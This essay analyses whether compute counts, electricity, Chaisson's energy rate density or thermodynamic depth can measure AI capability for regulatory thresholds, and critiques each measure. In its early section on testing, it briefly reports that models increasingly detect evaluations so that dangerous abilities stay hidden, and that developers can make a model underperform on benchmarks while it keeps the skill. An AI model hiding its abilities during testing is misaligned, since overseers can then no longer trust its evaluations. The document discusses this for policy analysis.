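# Can energy, compute or thermodynamic complexity measure AI capability for oversight?

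## What a stand-in for AI capability must do

Physical measures of AI capability are quantities that someone can count or meter, such as the electricity a data centre draws or the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They stand in for what the model can do, which is harder to observe. Governments already use the number of training operations. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and a Californian law sets its threshold at 10^26. Other candidates come from outside computing. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed energy rate density, the energy flowing through a system each second per gram of its mass, as a measure of complexity for stars, animals and machines.

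Such proxies are appealing mostly because they are available before a model's abilities are known. A government worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons would do better to regulate models directly by their ability to assist with these, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes. But developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it, and some duties have to apply before then. A developer who learns after release that a law covers its model can hardly change how it chose the training data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem for any measure that is available only late.

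Testing has its own problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will perform, or what risk it will pose, in real-world use. Models have also become more likely to detect that they are being tested, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. These problems explain why regulators keep turning to operation counts, though they do not make such counts a good substitute for testing.

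### From electricity to dangerous capability

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, a computer's format for numbers with a fractional part, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The amount of computation is counted in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 would take roughly 53,000 such chips for a week, or about 1,000 for a year, and more in practice because chips in real training runs fall short of their top speed.

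Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Post-training then shapes and extends the model's abilities, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers a question or carries out a task.

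Energy and power differ in the same way as operations and speed. Energy is an amount, measured in joules, and power is the rate of using it, measured in watts (joules per second). If a chip like the one above draws 400 watts, it uses about 242 million joules (67 kilowatt-hours) in a week and performs about 780 billion operations per joule.

A capability is a task that a system can perform, together with how well it performs that task under given conditions. From here on, a model's capability means what it can do under favourable conditions, when a skilled tester draws out its abilities. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon.

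Every physical measure relies on a chain of relationships. Electricity powers chips, chips perform operations, operations train a model, training produces general capability, and some general capability is dangerous. Any one of these relationships can weaken even if the others stay strong.

If a new chip performs twice as many operations per joule, a training run with the same number of operations needs half the electricity. An electricity meter also cannot separate the power used to train a model from the power used to cool the building or answer customers' questions.

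A trained model's capability depends on the number of operations used in training and on algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability a training method yields per operation. Scaling laws describe regular relationships between training compute and a model's loss, its average error in predicting data, but better methods shift those relationships. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He credited much of the recent progress to algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

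Models with similar loss can also differ in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pre-training losses were about the same. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Even with the same training method, the relationship between loss and capability is uneven. Heim and Koessler note that larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and that a steady fall in loss can produce sudden jumps in ability, or apparent jumps when a test gives credit only for exactly right answers.

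The last link, from general to dangerous capability, may be the weakest. Models have what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "jagged" abilities, excelling at hard problems and failing at some easy ones, so a general score is not enough to show what a model can do in a virology laboratory. Narrow models weaken the link further because, by Heim and Koessler's account, specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models. Whether a dangerous capability leads to harm depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself, and counts of joules or operations give no information about either.

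Each imperfect link in the chain weakens the correlation between a measure and dangerous capability. If each of the four links had a correlation of 0.9 and the disturbances to each were independent, electricity would correlate with dangerous capability at 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Training compute, which enters the chain one link later, would reach about 0.73. These numbers are invented and the real disturbances are surely not independent, but the further up the chain a measure sits, the more can disturb its relationship to dangerous capability. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk for this reason.

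Measurements taken further down arrive later and are usually harder to get. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which is loss in another form. Perplexity would reflect better pre-training methods, which an operation count misses. But before pre-training, a developer can only forecast it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity also leaves out reinforcement learning. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes the same tradeoff at its two extremes. Regulators can measure training compute reliably, though it may predict risk poorly, while statistics on how people use a released model may predict risk well but be hard to collect.

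### Five questions to ask of any measure

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute useful to a regulator, and Bommasani and colleagues offer three practical considerations for any threshold. The lists overlap, and five questions cover most of both.

A stand-in for capability must sort models by capability even when they are close to a regulatory threshold, where the training compute of two rivals may differ only by a factor of two or three. A strong correlation across all models is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because their training compute differs by many powers of ten and almost any sensible measure of scale will separate the largest from the smallest.

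A stand-in for AI capability should be something a regulator can know early. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, from the planned size of the model and its data, and they have good reason to do so carefully because the run may cost many millions of dollars. A regulator can't use the number of users this way, because a model has no users until it is released.

Outsiders should be able to check a stand-in for capability. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing earlier AI rules in New York, that few companies may comply with a rule if they decide for themselves whether it covers them. A cloud company that rents out chips can count the operations a customer performs without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. A capability score is harder to verify because the checker may have to repeat the test. However, a checkable quantity is of little use to outsiders who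 lack access to it, and the large laboratories mostly keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

A stand-in for AI capability must keep the same meaning over time. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, so models just under a fixed compute threshold become more capable each year, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. Cheaper hardware is an argument for raising it, because it lets smaller developers reach the threshold without making any model there more dangerous. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the operations a dollar buys on AI chips double about every 2.1 years. Sara Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, regards fixed numbers as shortsighted for this kind of reason.

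A stand-in for capability should be hard to lower without lowering capability itself, because any number that triggers a duty gives developers a reason to bring it down. With a fixed training method, cutting training compute reduces capability, which Heim and Koessler count strongly in favour of compute as a measure. A developer can more easily make a model do badly on a particular benchmark while it keeps the underlying skill. But developers can also get around a limit on training compute by training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), or by letting a model compute for longer when it answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists both among the ways to gain capability that a training threshold does not capture.

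### Misses and false alarms

A measure can do well on several of these questions and still be useless. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which uses of compute count as making AI more capable, so that a law or agreement could limit them. They observe that a simple definition covering everything an AI company does would meet all their basic requirements. It would leave out no relevant activity and nobody could game it, but it would also restrict safety research. They choose a narrower definition, while holding that wrongly including an activity is better than wrongly leaving one out.

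Two standard quantities describe this choice. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that a measure flags, and specificity is the share of harmless models that it does not flag. A dangerous model that the measure does not flag is a false negative, or miss, and a harmless model that it flags is a false positive, or false alarm.

Imagine 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 harmless, and three possible compute thresholds, each ten times lower than the one before.

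| Threshold | Dangerous models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 5 | 3 | 50% | 97% |
| Middle | 8 | 2 | 18 | 80% | 80% |
| Low | 10 | 0 | 45 | 100% | 50% |

Moving from the high line to the middle one catches three more dangerous models but also flags 15 more harmless ones, or five false alarms for each extra catch. Moving from the middle line to the low one catches the last two dangerous models but adds 27 false alarms, or 13.5 for each extra catch. The best line therefore depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. The middle line is best if a miss does ten times as much damage, and the low line is best if it does a hundred times as much.

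Because dangerous models are rare in this example, even a decent measure flags mostly harmless ones. At the middle line, with sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, only 8 of the 26 flagged models are dangerous. Moving the line to flag fewer harmless models would also miss more dangerous ones. Avoiding that tradeoff requires a better measure or a second test of the flagged models.

The example also shows the effect of drift. Suppose better methods cut the compute that every model needs to a tenth. The middle line then sorts the models exactly as the high line used to, with five misses instead of two, even though the law hasn't changed.

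A real dispute over misses and false alarms was under way at the end of 2026. Anthropic wanted the threshold for large developers lowered from 10^26 operations to 10^25, and McCandlish warned that the higher number alone could miss some capable models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the lower number could burden smaller developers and so favour their richer competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

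### Three uses of a measure

How much either error matters depends on what happens to a model once it crosses the line.

The mildest use of a stand-in is to choose which developers to examine. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must, for example, notify the authorities or test the model and report the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and assesses the ecological risk more fully only if it does. A false alarm then leads to some paperwork and testing, which is tolerable, so a crude measure can be good enough if it misses few models that need examining. Heim and Koessler defend this role for training compute. Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic, but think compute thresholds may work best in this role if governments use them at all.

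A measure can also decide what a developer may do, such as whether it may release a model or which safeguards it must keep in place. A false alarm then blocks a harmless model, and a miss officially clears a dangerous one. Some physical measures can support such decisions. American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and a laboratory result can settle whether a product may be sold because lead itself is the poison. Computing operations are not harmful in themselves, so it seems right that Heim and Koessler want capability tests and risk assessments to govern most decisions of this kind. They make an exception for a few precautions, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft, provided the developer can drop them after showing that the model is safe enough.

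The third use is a ceiling that nobody may cross, at least for a time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a ceiling on training compute. It argues that because capability tests cannot rule out dangers no one has thought of, compute should set the limit and the tests should help regulators adjust it over time, which reverses the usual order of filter and test. Other checks can catch a dangerous model that a filter misses, but a ceiling is only adequate if every model below it is safe. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for this. Advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and any model a developer can train below the limit must remain harmless. The second condition requires perfect sensitivity, even as methods improve over the years.

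A ceiling also gives developers the strongest reason to get around it, whatever quantity it limits. Pachocki's proposal included voluntary limits, based partly on loss, that a laboratory would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models to an agreed standard. Anthropic responded, in Lorica's summary, that a cap on pre-training would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would give them time to find better training methods.

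## Chaisson's energy rate density

Chaisson writes energy rate density as Φm, and since his book *Cosmic Evolution* (2001) he has used it to place galaxies, plants, animals, societies and machines on a single scale of complexity. His subject is natural history since the big bang, and he did not design the measure for regulators. He argued in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012) that people should not and could not halt the growth of machines. But his examples include computers, so his data show how Φm would behave if a regulator used it.

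### Power divided by mass

Chaisson calculates Φm by dividing a system's power by its mass, and expresses it in ergs per second per gram (erg/s/g). An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, so one watt per kilogram equals 10^4 erg/s/g.

By Chaisson's figures, an adult eats about 2,700 kilocalories a day, or 11.3 million joules, which averages about 130 watts. Dividing by a body mass of 70 kilograms gives 1.9 watts per kilogram, or roughly 2 × 10^4 erg/s/g. The Sun puts out 4 × 10^26 watts but has a mass of 2 × 10^30 kilograms, so its energy rate density is only 2 erg/s/g, about one ten-thousandth of a person's.

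The brain's value is also its power divided by its mass. A resting adult uses about 81 watts, and the brain takes 20–25% of that, or 16 to 20 watts. The brain has about 2% of the body's mass, or 1.4 kilograms, so it uses 12 to 15 watts per kilogram. Chaisson uses the top of this range.

Most of the values below come from Chaisson's *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* (2010). The brain figure comes from his later work.

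| System | Φm (erg/s/g) | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Sun | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 900 | 0.09 |
| Animals | 40,000 | 4 |
| Human brain | 150,000 | 15 |
| Human society | 500,000 | 50 |

Chaisson divides by mass because he takes living things to be more complex than stars. Stars and galaxies handle vastly more energy than anything alive, so ranking by energy, or by energy per second, would put them far above every plant and animal. Dividing by mass removes the effect of size and gives the order he expects. This is a sensible way to look for a measure, but the order of stars and living things can't also be strong evidence for the measure, since he used it to choose the formula.

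The case for Φm as a measure of complexity is stronger for stars, because astronomers can describe their structure without using Φm. A star ten times as massive as the Sun has a Φm of about 600 while it fuses hydrogen, 1,800 with helium, 2,600 with carbon and 4,000 with oxygen. Over the same period it develops concentric shells of different elements and steeper differences in temperature and density, so its structure becomes more complex as its energy flow increases. The star then explodes, which fits Chaisson's view that each kind of system has an optimum range of energy flow, outside which it gets either too little to sustain it or enough to destroy it.

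### Computers, engines and brains

Chaisson calculated Φm for computers he had used and for ENIAC, a room-sized American computer from the 1940s. He gives the larger masses in tons, apparently American tons of 907 kilograms.

| Computer | Power | Mass | Φm (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1940s | 50 kW | 8.5 tons | 6.4 × 10^4 |
| UNIVAC, 1950s | 125 kW | 14.5 tons | 9.5 × 10^4 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1970s (one cabinet) | 22 kW | under 1 ton | 3.2 × 10^5 |
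| Desktop, 1990 | 250 W | 13 kg | 2.0 × 10^5 |
| MacBook laptop, about 2010 | 60 W | 2.2 kg | 2.8 × 10^5 |

After the third row, Φm fails as a measure of what computers can do. The laptop has a lower Φm than the Cray-1, although Chaisson describes the laptop as virtually equal to the early supercomputers in capability and speed. Power fell about 370-fold and mass about 310-fold between the Cray-1 cabinet and the laptop. Φm depends only on the ratio of the two, so it fell slightly despite an enormous advance in computing.

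Chaisson nevertheless suggests that the growth of Φm parallels Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and may even be the reason for it. His own numbers make this hard to believe. Intel's 8080 chip of the 1970s had about 6,000 transistors, and the best chip he mentions in *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric* (Chaisson, 2011) had more than 100,000 times as many. Over roughly the same decades, Φm for whole computers fell slightly, from 3.2 × 10^5 to 2.8 × 10^5.

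The mismatch is clearer with engines. Daimler's 1899 single-cylinder petrol engine has a value of 2.2 × 10^5, higher than the human brain and the 1990 desktop. The Wright brothers' 1903 engine has a value of about 10^6, more than three times the laptop's. An F-35 fighter reaches 8.2 × 10^7, nearly 300 times the laptop's value and about 550 times the brain's.

Chaisson accepts the ranking of aircraft above computers, arguing that modern aircraft contain computers along with much other advanced equipment and have to operate in three dimensions, as birds do. This is a reasonable point about aircraft, but it does not explain the values he calculated. He obtained the fighter values by converting engine thrust into power at about 500 watts per newton. Power is thrust multiplied by speed, so this assumes a speed of about 500 metres per second for every jet, and the values are thrust-to-weight ratios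 in other units. If engineers removed the flight computers from an F-35, it could no longer fly, yet its calculated value would rise very slightly because it would be lighter.

Some of the aircraft figures also need checking. Chaisson gives the Boeing 747-400 an energy rate density of 2.7 × 10^7 erg/s/g, but the 110 megawatts and 180 tons he cites work out to between 6 and 7 × 10^6 erg/s/g.

Energy rate density varies little between brains, the natural place to look for a connection with intelligence. According to Chaisson, brains from insects to whales are all within a small factor of 10^5, although their masses span about six orders of magnitude. The value is about 10^5 for a mouse's brain and 1.5 × 10^5 for a human's. He suggests that humans have the highest value among living primates, but his figure for primate brains in general is higher, at 2 × 10^5.

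In 2011 Chaisson thought that such comparisons might be a better sign of intelligence than the ratio of brain mass to body mass, if the data existed. He was more careful in his 2012 chapter for a book about the technological singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will soon surpass and perhaps replace our own. Beneath a graph that shows machines rising past the human brain, he warns that Φm is a proposed measure of complexity, "not necessarily of intelligence". He adds that he does not claim machines are smarter than people, and that the data can't settle whether machines will come to dominate us. Using Φm to gauge AI capability therefore goes beyond what Chaisson claims for it.

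### Solis's objections

Whether Φm measures complexity is a separate dispute. The metric's most thorough critic is Ken Solis, a physician who writes about big history, the field that studies human history as a recent part of the history of the universe. In *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, Solis (2023) found five main faults in Chaisson's 2001 book, though he admires and recommends it. Chaisson had already addressed several of these points in papers published after the book.

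Solis begins with Chaisson's definition, which counts a system as complex if its connected parts show intricacy, variety or involvement. Researchers in the field usually require more, and Solis collects seven features: many interacting parts, constant change, a structure between rigid order and randomness, behaviour one would not predict from the parts alone, self-organisation, outputs out of proportion to inputs, and adaptation. He would require at least five. In his view, cars, aircraft and computer chips have only the first, yet they rank near the top of Chaisson's scale. He estimates that the definition has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of about 20%, meaning that it includes every complex system and about four-fifths of the systems that aren't complex. The specificity figure is weak evidence because it comes from five cases that Solis classified himself.

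Chaisson answers that all these systems differ in degree, not in kind. In 2011 he specifically rejected the idea that powered machines have a different sort of complexity because they serve the people who built them. Solis grants that a scale running from galaxies to laptops needs a definition that covers both, but he is right that such a broad definition has a drawback. AI models would also do better than jets on Solis's list, since AI developers are used to finding abilities nobody had predicted, which would alarm engineers if they found them in a jet.

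A more damaging criticism is that Chaisson tests Φm only against itself. Solis compares this to a doctor who claims that a new test detects every heart attack, after using the same test to decide who had one. Solis's example is galaxies, which have a lower Φm than the Sun. Chaisson concludes that they are simpler than stars, even though a galaxy contains billions of stars and much else. Chaisson had once written that the Milky Way was as complex as life in a tide pool or a tropical forest, but he later withdrew the remark as a subjective impression. He does offer some independent reasons for the change, such as surveys suggesting that a galaxy's form may depend mostly on its mass, so the argument isn't wholly circular.

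Solis finds a clearer failure in the book's treatment of fuels. Chaisson ranks hay, softwood, hardwood and coal by the energy they release when burned, and takes the ranking as a sign of increasingly ordered structure. Solis replies that natural gas releases about twice as much energy as hard coal, even though it is a disordered cloud of very simple molecules.

Chaisson defends the missing comparisons by saying that the rival measures are worse. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (Chaisson, 2014), he argues that measures based on information or entropy are hard to define and harder to apply, and that counting genes or DNA gives absurd results. The human genome has 3.2 billion base pairs, while a lungfish's has about 133 billion. Humans have around 22,300 genes, a banana 37,000 and an apple 57,000. These are good reasons to distrust genome size, but they don't show that Φm is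 any better. Φm can be tested in the same way, and it also gives an absurd result for bacteria, as described below.

Solis also thinks that specialists' neglect of Φm is a reason for caution. Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complexity, had collected more than 40 complexity measures but learned of this one from Solis. Specialists have not neglected it completely, since the institute's own press has published a chapter, *Complexity in Big History*, that cites Chaisson's book and papers. Even complete neglect would be weak evidence against Φm.

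The third fault is that Chaisson defines Φm with free energy, the part that can do useful work, but the book's figures are for total energy, including what the system wastes as heat. If two engines did the same work, one at 50% efficiency and the other at 25%, the less efficient one would have twice the value and look more complex. Chaisson admits the substitution and says that he wants only to show general trends. This is a fair reply for his purpose, since a factor of two or even ten hardly matters on a scale that runs from 0.5 to 80 million, but it would matter a great deal when comparing two computers.

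It is also unclear how to make the correction. Solis cites estimates that thinking adds at most about 5% to the brain's energy use, with the rest going to maintenance and other functions. If only that 5% counted, the brain's value would fall to 7,500, well below ENIAC's. The correction would require deciding which of a system's activities are useful, so the measure would no longer be a simple physical quantity.

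Bacteria are the most awkward biological case for Φm. According to the book, the soil bacterium *Azotobacter* can reach 10^7 erg/s/g and *E. coli* 10^6. A person riding a bicycle reaches about 10^5, and the average plant 900. If a lungfish ranking above a human counts against genome size, *E. coli* ranking above a cyclist should count against Φm.

Chaisson explains the high energy rate densities of very small organisms by their large surface area relative to volume, and by the fact that a single cell must carry out all of life's functions. He adds that Azotobacter's high rate is temporary, because it turns into a dormant spore when food runs out. Solis objects that *E. coli* does not form spores, so dormancy can't be the whole explanation.

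Chaisson gives a better answer in the 2011 paper, where he insists on comparing resting rates with resting rates. A horse uses about 8 × 10^3 erg/s/g at rest, 3 × 10^5 in regular exercise and 5 × 10^5 at full exertion, so comparing animals at different levels of exertion could put almost any animal above almost any other. He also regards some outliers as inevitable in such a wide survey. But he does not keep to resting rates himself. He treats the rate of energy use during an activity as a sign of the activity's complexity, with leisurely fishing at 3 × 10^4, playing the violin at 5 × 10^4 and cycling at 2 × 10^5, and he mentions the difficulty of balancing a moving bicycle. Solis points out that most of a cyclist's energy goes into the large leg muscles and very little into balance.

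Theodore Modis made the same complaint in a comment printed with Chaisson's 2012 chapter. He called Φm the best attempt he had seen to quantify complexity rigorously, but thought nobody would accept that cycling is ten times as complex as playing the violin. Chaisson's figures give a ratio of only four, but that is also hard to accept.

### Which mass?

Solis's most striking example is a computer chip, Intel's Pentium II. The book gives it a value of 10^11 erg/s/g, against 1.5 × 10^5 for the human brain, and Chaisson wrote there that such chips are more complex than people, though not more sentient. The Technium's *From Slumber to the Fires of Computation* reproduces the book's table, with the Pentium at the top, and calls the computer chip the most energetically active thing in the known universe. An earlier column about Chaisson's work, in Science Musings (2000), put the Pentium at more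 than 10^10, about a tenth of the book's figure.

It isn't clear what mass would give 10^11, which equals 10 million watts per kilogram. If the chip draws 30 watts, which is plausible for a Pentium II, its mass would have to be 3 milligrams. A square centimetre of silicon half a millimetre thick weighs about 120 milligrams, which would give 2.5 × 10^9. The higher figure therefore seems to count only a thin layer of the chip, perhaps the part that holds the transistors. For a whole laptop, the value is 2.8 × 10^5. Φm thus falls by a factor of about 360,000 from the chip in the book to the laptop in the later papers, mostly because the laptop figure includes the mass of the case, screen and battery.

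In 2011, 12 years before Solis's critique, Chaisson dropped the chip values as probably futile because chips do nothing by themselves. He now assigns Φm only to whole systems, not to parts such as chips, single neurons or spark plugs. Solis's example therefore counts against the book but not against the current version of the measure. Without the chips, the gap between computers and brains shrinks from a factor of several hundred thousand to about two, though the laptop still has the higher value.

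The new rule is hard to apply consistently. A brain does nothing by itself either, yet Chaisson gives brains values separate from the bodies that feed and cool them, and engines values separate from their vehicles. For human society, he divides 18 trillion watts by the mass of 7 billion people, leaving out the mass of buildings and roads. Yet food supplies only about 130 of the 2,600 watts per person, and nearly all the rest flows through machines and buildings. Even the Milky Way's value depends on which mass is counted. In the 2011 paper, it is about 0.3 without dark matter and at most 0.1 with it.

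These problems need not invalidate a trend across the whole history of the universe, because galaxies would remain at the bottom of the graph even if their value changed by a factor of three. A regulator comparing similar machines needs more precision, since an error of that size could change how they rank.

### An AI server rack

Today's large AI models run on racks, tall cabinets in which dozens of chips work as one machine. NVIDIA's DGX GB200 rack has 72 AI chips and uses about 120 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware* guide. *GB300 NVL72*, a description of the next rack model by the Indian supplier RDP, lists a power of 120 kilowatts and a mass of 1.36 tonnes.

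Dividing 120,000 watts by 1,360 kilograms gives 88 watts per kilogram, so Φm is about 8.8 × 10^5 erg/s/g. That is six times the value for the human brain and three times the value for the laptop. It is also just under the 9.1 × 10^5 that Chaisson calculated for the average American passenger car of 2004, and a little below the value for the Wright brothers' engine.

The boundary problem arises here too, because the value depends on which power figure is used and which parts are counted. Lenovo, which sells its own version of the GB300 rack, specifies 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155 depending on the workload. With the same mass, those figures give 9.9 × 10^5 and 1.1 × 10^6. Lenovo also lists 18 processor trays at 29 kilograms each and nine trays that connect them at 17 kilograms each, for a total of 675 kilograms. If only the trays count, on the view that the cabinet and plumbing do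 no computing, the value at 135 kilowatts doubles to 2 × 10^6. Including the cooling plant and the building would give a much lower value.

Even if a regulator settled all this with a standard rule, the measure would still be a poor guide to computing performance. ENIAC could do about 5,000 additions a second, and RDP lists the GB300 rack at 1.08 × 10^18 operations a second in a very low-precision format. The two kinds of operation are not directly comparable, but the gap is around fourteen orders of magnitude, while Φm rose 14-fold.

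A short formula shows why. Let R be the number of operations a machine performs per second, E the number it performs per joule, and M its mass. Its power is R divided by E, so

Φm = R / (E × M).

Φm rises when hardware runs faster but falls when it becomes more efficient. If engineers doubled the rack's operations per joule without changing its speed or mass, it would draw 60 kilowatts and its Φm would halve to 4.4 × 10^5. A regulator who relied on Φm would record a large drop in complexity, even though the rack would still run the same AI model and give the same answers.

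In practice, manufacturers use most of the gain in efficiency to fit in more computing, until the cooling can't remove any more heat. For example, NVIDIA's newest rack, Vera Rubin, performs 1,260 × 10^15 operations a second at eight-bit precision, against 360 × 10^15 for the GB200 rack in NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* specifications. Running the same AI model, it produces up to ten times as much text per megawatt, according to NVIDIA.

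The Vera Rubin rack's Φm has probably hardly changed. NVIDIA allows for 40,000 of the new chips in a 100-megawatt facility, or 180 kilowatts per 72-chip rack, including the facility's other equipment. The rack weighs nearly two tons, according to Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt*. Its Φm is therefore about 9 × 10^5 to 10^6, or lower if the other equipment's power is excluded. These rough inputs suggest that the power density of AI hardware mostly reflects how well engineers can cool it.

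### One rack, many models

So far the comparison has been between machines. The thing that a regulator worries about is the trained model, and here Φm fails completely.

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that the hardware uses in its calculations. The same rack can run different models at different times. NVIDIA advertises the performance of its Vera Rubin systems on several, from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to one with 2 trillion. Changing the model does not change the rack's mass or, under the same load, the power it draws, so Φm stays the same.

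Two models of the same size and design can have different capabilities but the same Φm. Developers could train one on everything they can find, including detailed virology, and remove the dangerous material before training the other. Both would perform the same number of operations for every word they produce. On the same rack, with the same number of users, they would draw practically the same power, and both would have a Φm of about 8.8 × 10^5. So would a third model of that size and design with random parameters, which could produce only gibberish. The models' capabilities differ because their parameter values differ, and measurements of mass and power can't detect that difference.

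Φm does vary with how busy the rack is. Lenovo's peak of 155 kilowatts is 15% above its standard rating, and an idle rack uses far less than either. A harmless chatbot with millions of users could therefore have a higher Φm than a dangerous model that only one person is using.

Similarly, someone who spends ten years learning chemistry ends up with a brain of about the same mass and power use as before, and so with about the same Φm. Chaisson's measure therefore can't distinguish a chemist from a novice, and there is no reason to expect it to distinguish more capable machines from less capable ones.

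Dividing by mass also throws away the scale of the operation, which is one of the few things that physical quantities can reveal about AI. Two identical racks have twice the power and twice the mass of one, so their Φm is the same. A thousand racks have the same value too. Time drops out as well, because Φm is a rate. To recover training compute, one has to put everything back:

training compute = Φm × mass × time × operations per joule.

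At its top eight-bit speed of 360 × 10^15 operations a second, a single GB200 rack would need about 322 days to perform 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold. A hundred racks would need a little over three days. In one day, a single rack would perform only 3 × 10^22 operations, less than a three-hundredth of the threshold. Φm is about 9 × 10^5 in all three cases, although only the first two runs would reach the threshold.

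The measure would also be easy to cheat. A developer could halve Φm without changing the model's capability by bolting 1.36 tonnes of steel to the rack.

### What a repaired Φm would still miss

Most of Solis's objections concern Φm as a general measure of complexity. Researchers could answer some of them by agreeing on what to weigh, comparing resting systems only with other resting systems, separating useful energy from waste where that makes sense, and checking the results against other measures in large samples. Solis suspects that the broad trend would hold, with average values rising from stars to bacteria to more complicated cells and multicellular organisms, but he doubts that Φm would be precise enough to improve on an informed guess.

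Chaisson's main claim for Φm is its breadth. He concedes that better measures may exist for each particular kind of system, but says no other seems able to cover them all. Regulators need to distinguish between AI systems that run on nearly identical hardware, so a scale that also includes galaxies doesn't help them. Even if Φm measured the complexity of physical objects perfectly, it could still give every model on a rack the same score. A regulator would be right to reject Φm for that reason, but the bacteria that are a problem for Chaisson are irrelevant to AI oversight.

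Assigning the energy used in training to the model instead of the machine doesn't make Φm usable, because there is no suitable mass to divide by. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy from one disk to another, and the mass of the disk has no bearing on what the model can do. Without the mass, Φm reduces to the electricity used in the training run.

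## Thermodynamic depth and other physical measures of complexity

Φm fails because two networks on the same hardware can have the same mass and power but different parameters. A measure based on the parameters, or on the process that produced them, might do better. There are many candidates. In a 2023 article in the Journal of Big History, Maximillian Barnett finds no consensus on how to measure complexity, even among big historians. Fred Spier, for example, counts a system's building blocks, the connections between them and the kinds of each. For a neural network, this is little more than the number of parameters, which training doesn't change.

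One test of the other candidates compares two networks of the same design. Developers train one on books, scientific papers and code, and the other on random characters for as many steps. Both runs take the same number of operations and about the same electricity, but the first network can write programs and the second can only produce gibberish. Any measure of capability should score the first network higher.

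### Chaisson's case against entropy and information

Most alternatives to Φm rely on entropy or information. In information theory, entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which of several possible things happened. In physics, it measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer can see.

Chaisson considered measures of both kinds and gave them up. His main reason, in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (Chaisson, 2015), is that scientists agree on what energy is and can measure it directly, which he thinks isn't true of entropy or information. He adds that his data show no sign of systems maximising or minimising entropy, as some theories would predict. Biologists don't agree on a measure of complexity either. Some use genome size, and others use body shape, the number of cell types or the network of ecological relationships. These measures often conflict.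 Sponges, for example, have few cell types but rich genomes.

This is a good argument about galaxies and sponges, but it is weaker for AI because a trained network is already a string of bits, so nobody has to decide how to encode it. Chaisson's working definition of complexity also allows "the information needed to describe a system" as an alternative to energy flow, so he objects to information more as a measurement than as an idea.

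A more serious problem for AI is that random strings contain the most information. An untrained network with random parameters would take at least as many bits to describe as a trained one. To avoid ranking randomness highest, several physicists in the 1980s looked for measures that would be low for both perfect order and complete randomness.

### Thermodynamic depth

Seth Lloyd, the collector of complexity measures whom Solis consulted, proposed thermodynamic depth with the physicist Heinz Pagels in 1988. They wanted to measure how hard it is to put something together. The depth of a state is the amount of information needed to identify the path that led to it, for someone who already knows that the system is in that state:

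depth = H(earlier states | present state),

where H is entropy in bits. A state is deep if the system could have reached it in a great many ways and took only one. Under certain statistical conditions, depth also equals the difference between the entropy of a coarse description of the system and that of a fine one, which gives the measure its connection with heat. Lloyd and Pagels concluded that salt crystals and gases at equilibrium are shallow and that the self-assembly of protein complexes is deep.

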